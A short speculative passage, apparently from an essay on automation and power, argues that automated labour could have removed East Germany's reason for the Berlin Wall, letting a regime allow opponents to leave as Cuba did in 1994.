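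Automated labour could even have removed the main reason for the Berlin Wall. East Germany built it in 1961 largely because it was losing workers, and in 1989 it was losing them again through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A party that did not need their labour could have opened the border and let its opponents leave, as Castro did in 1994.
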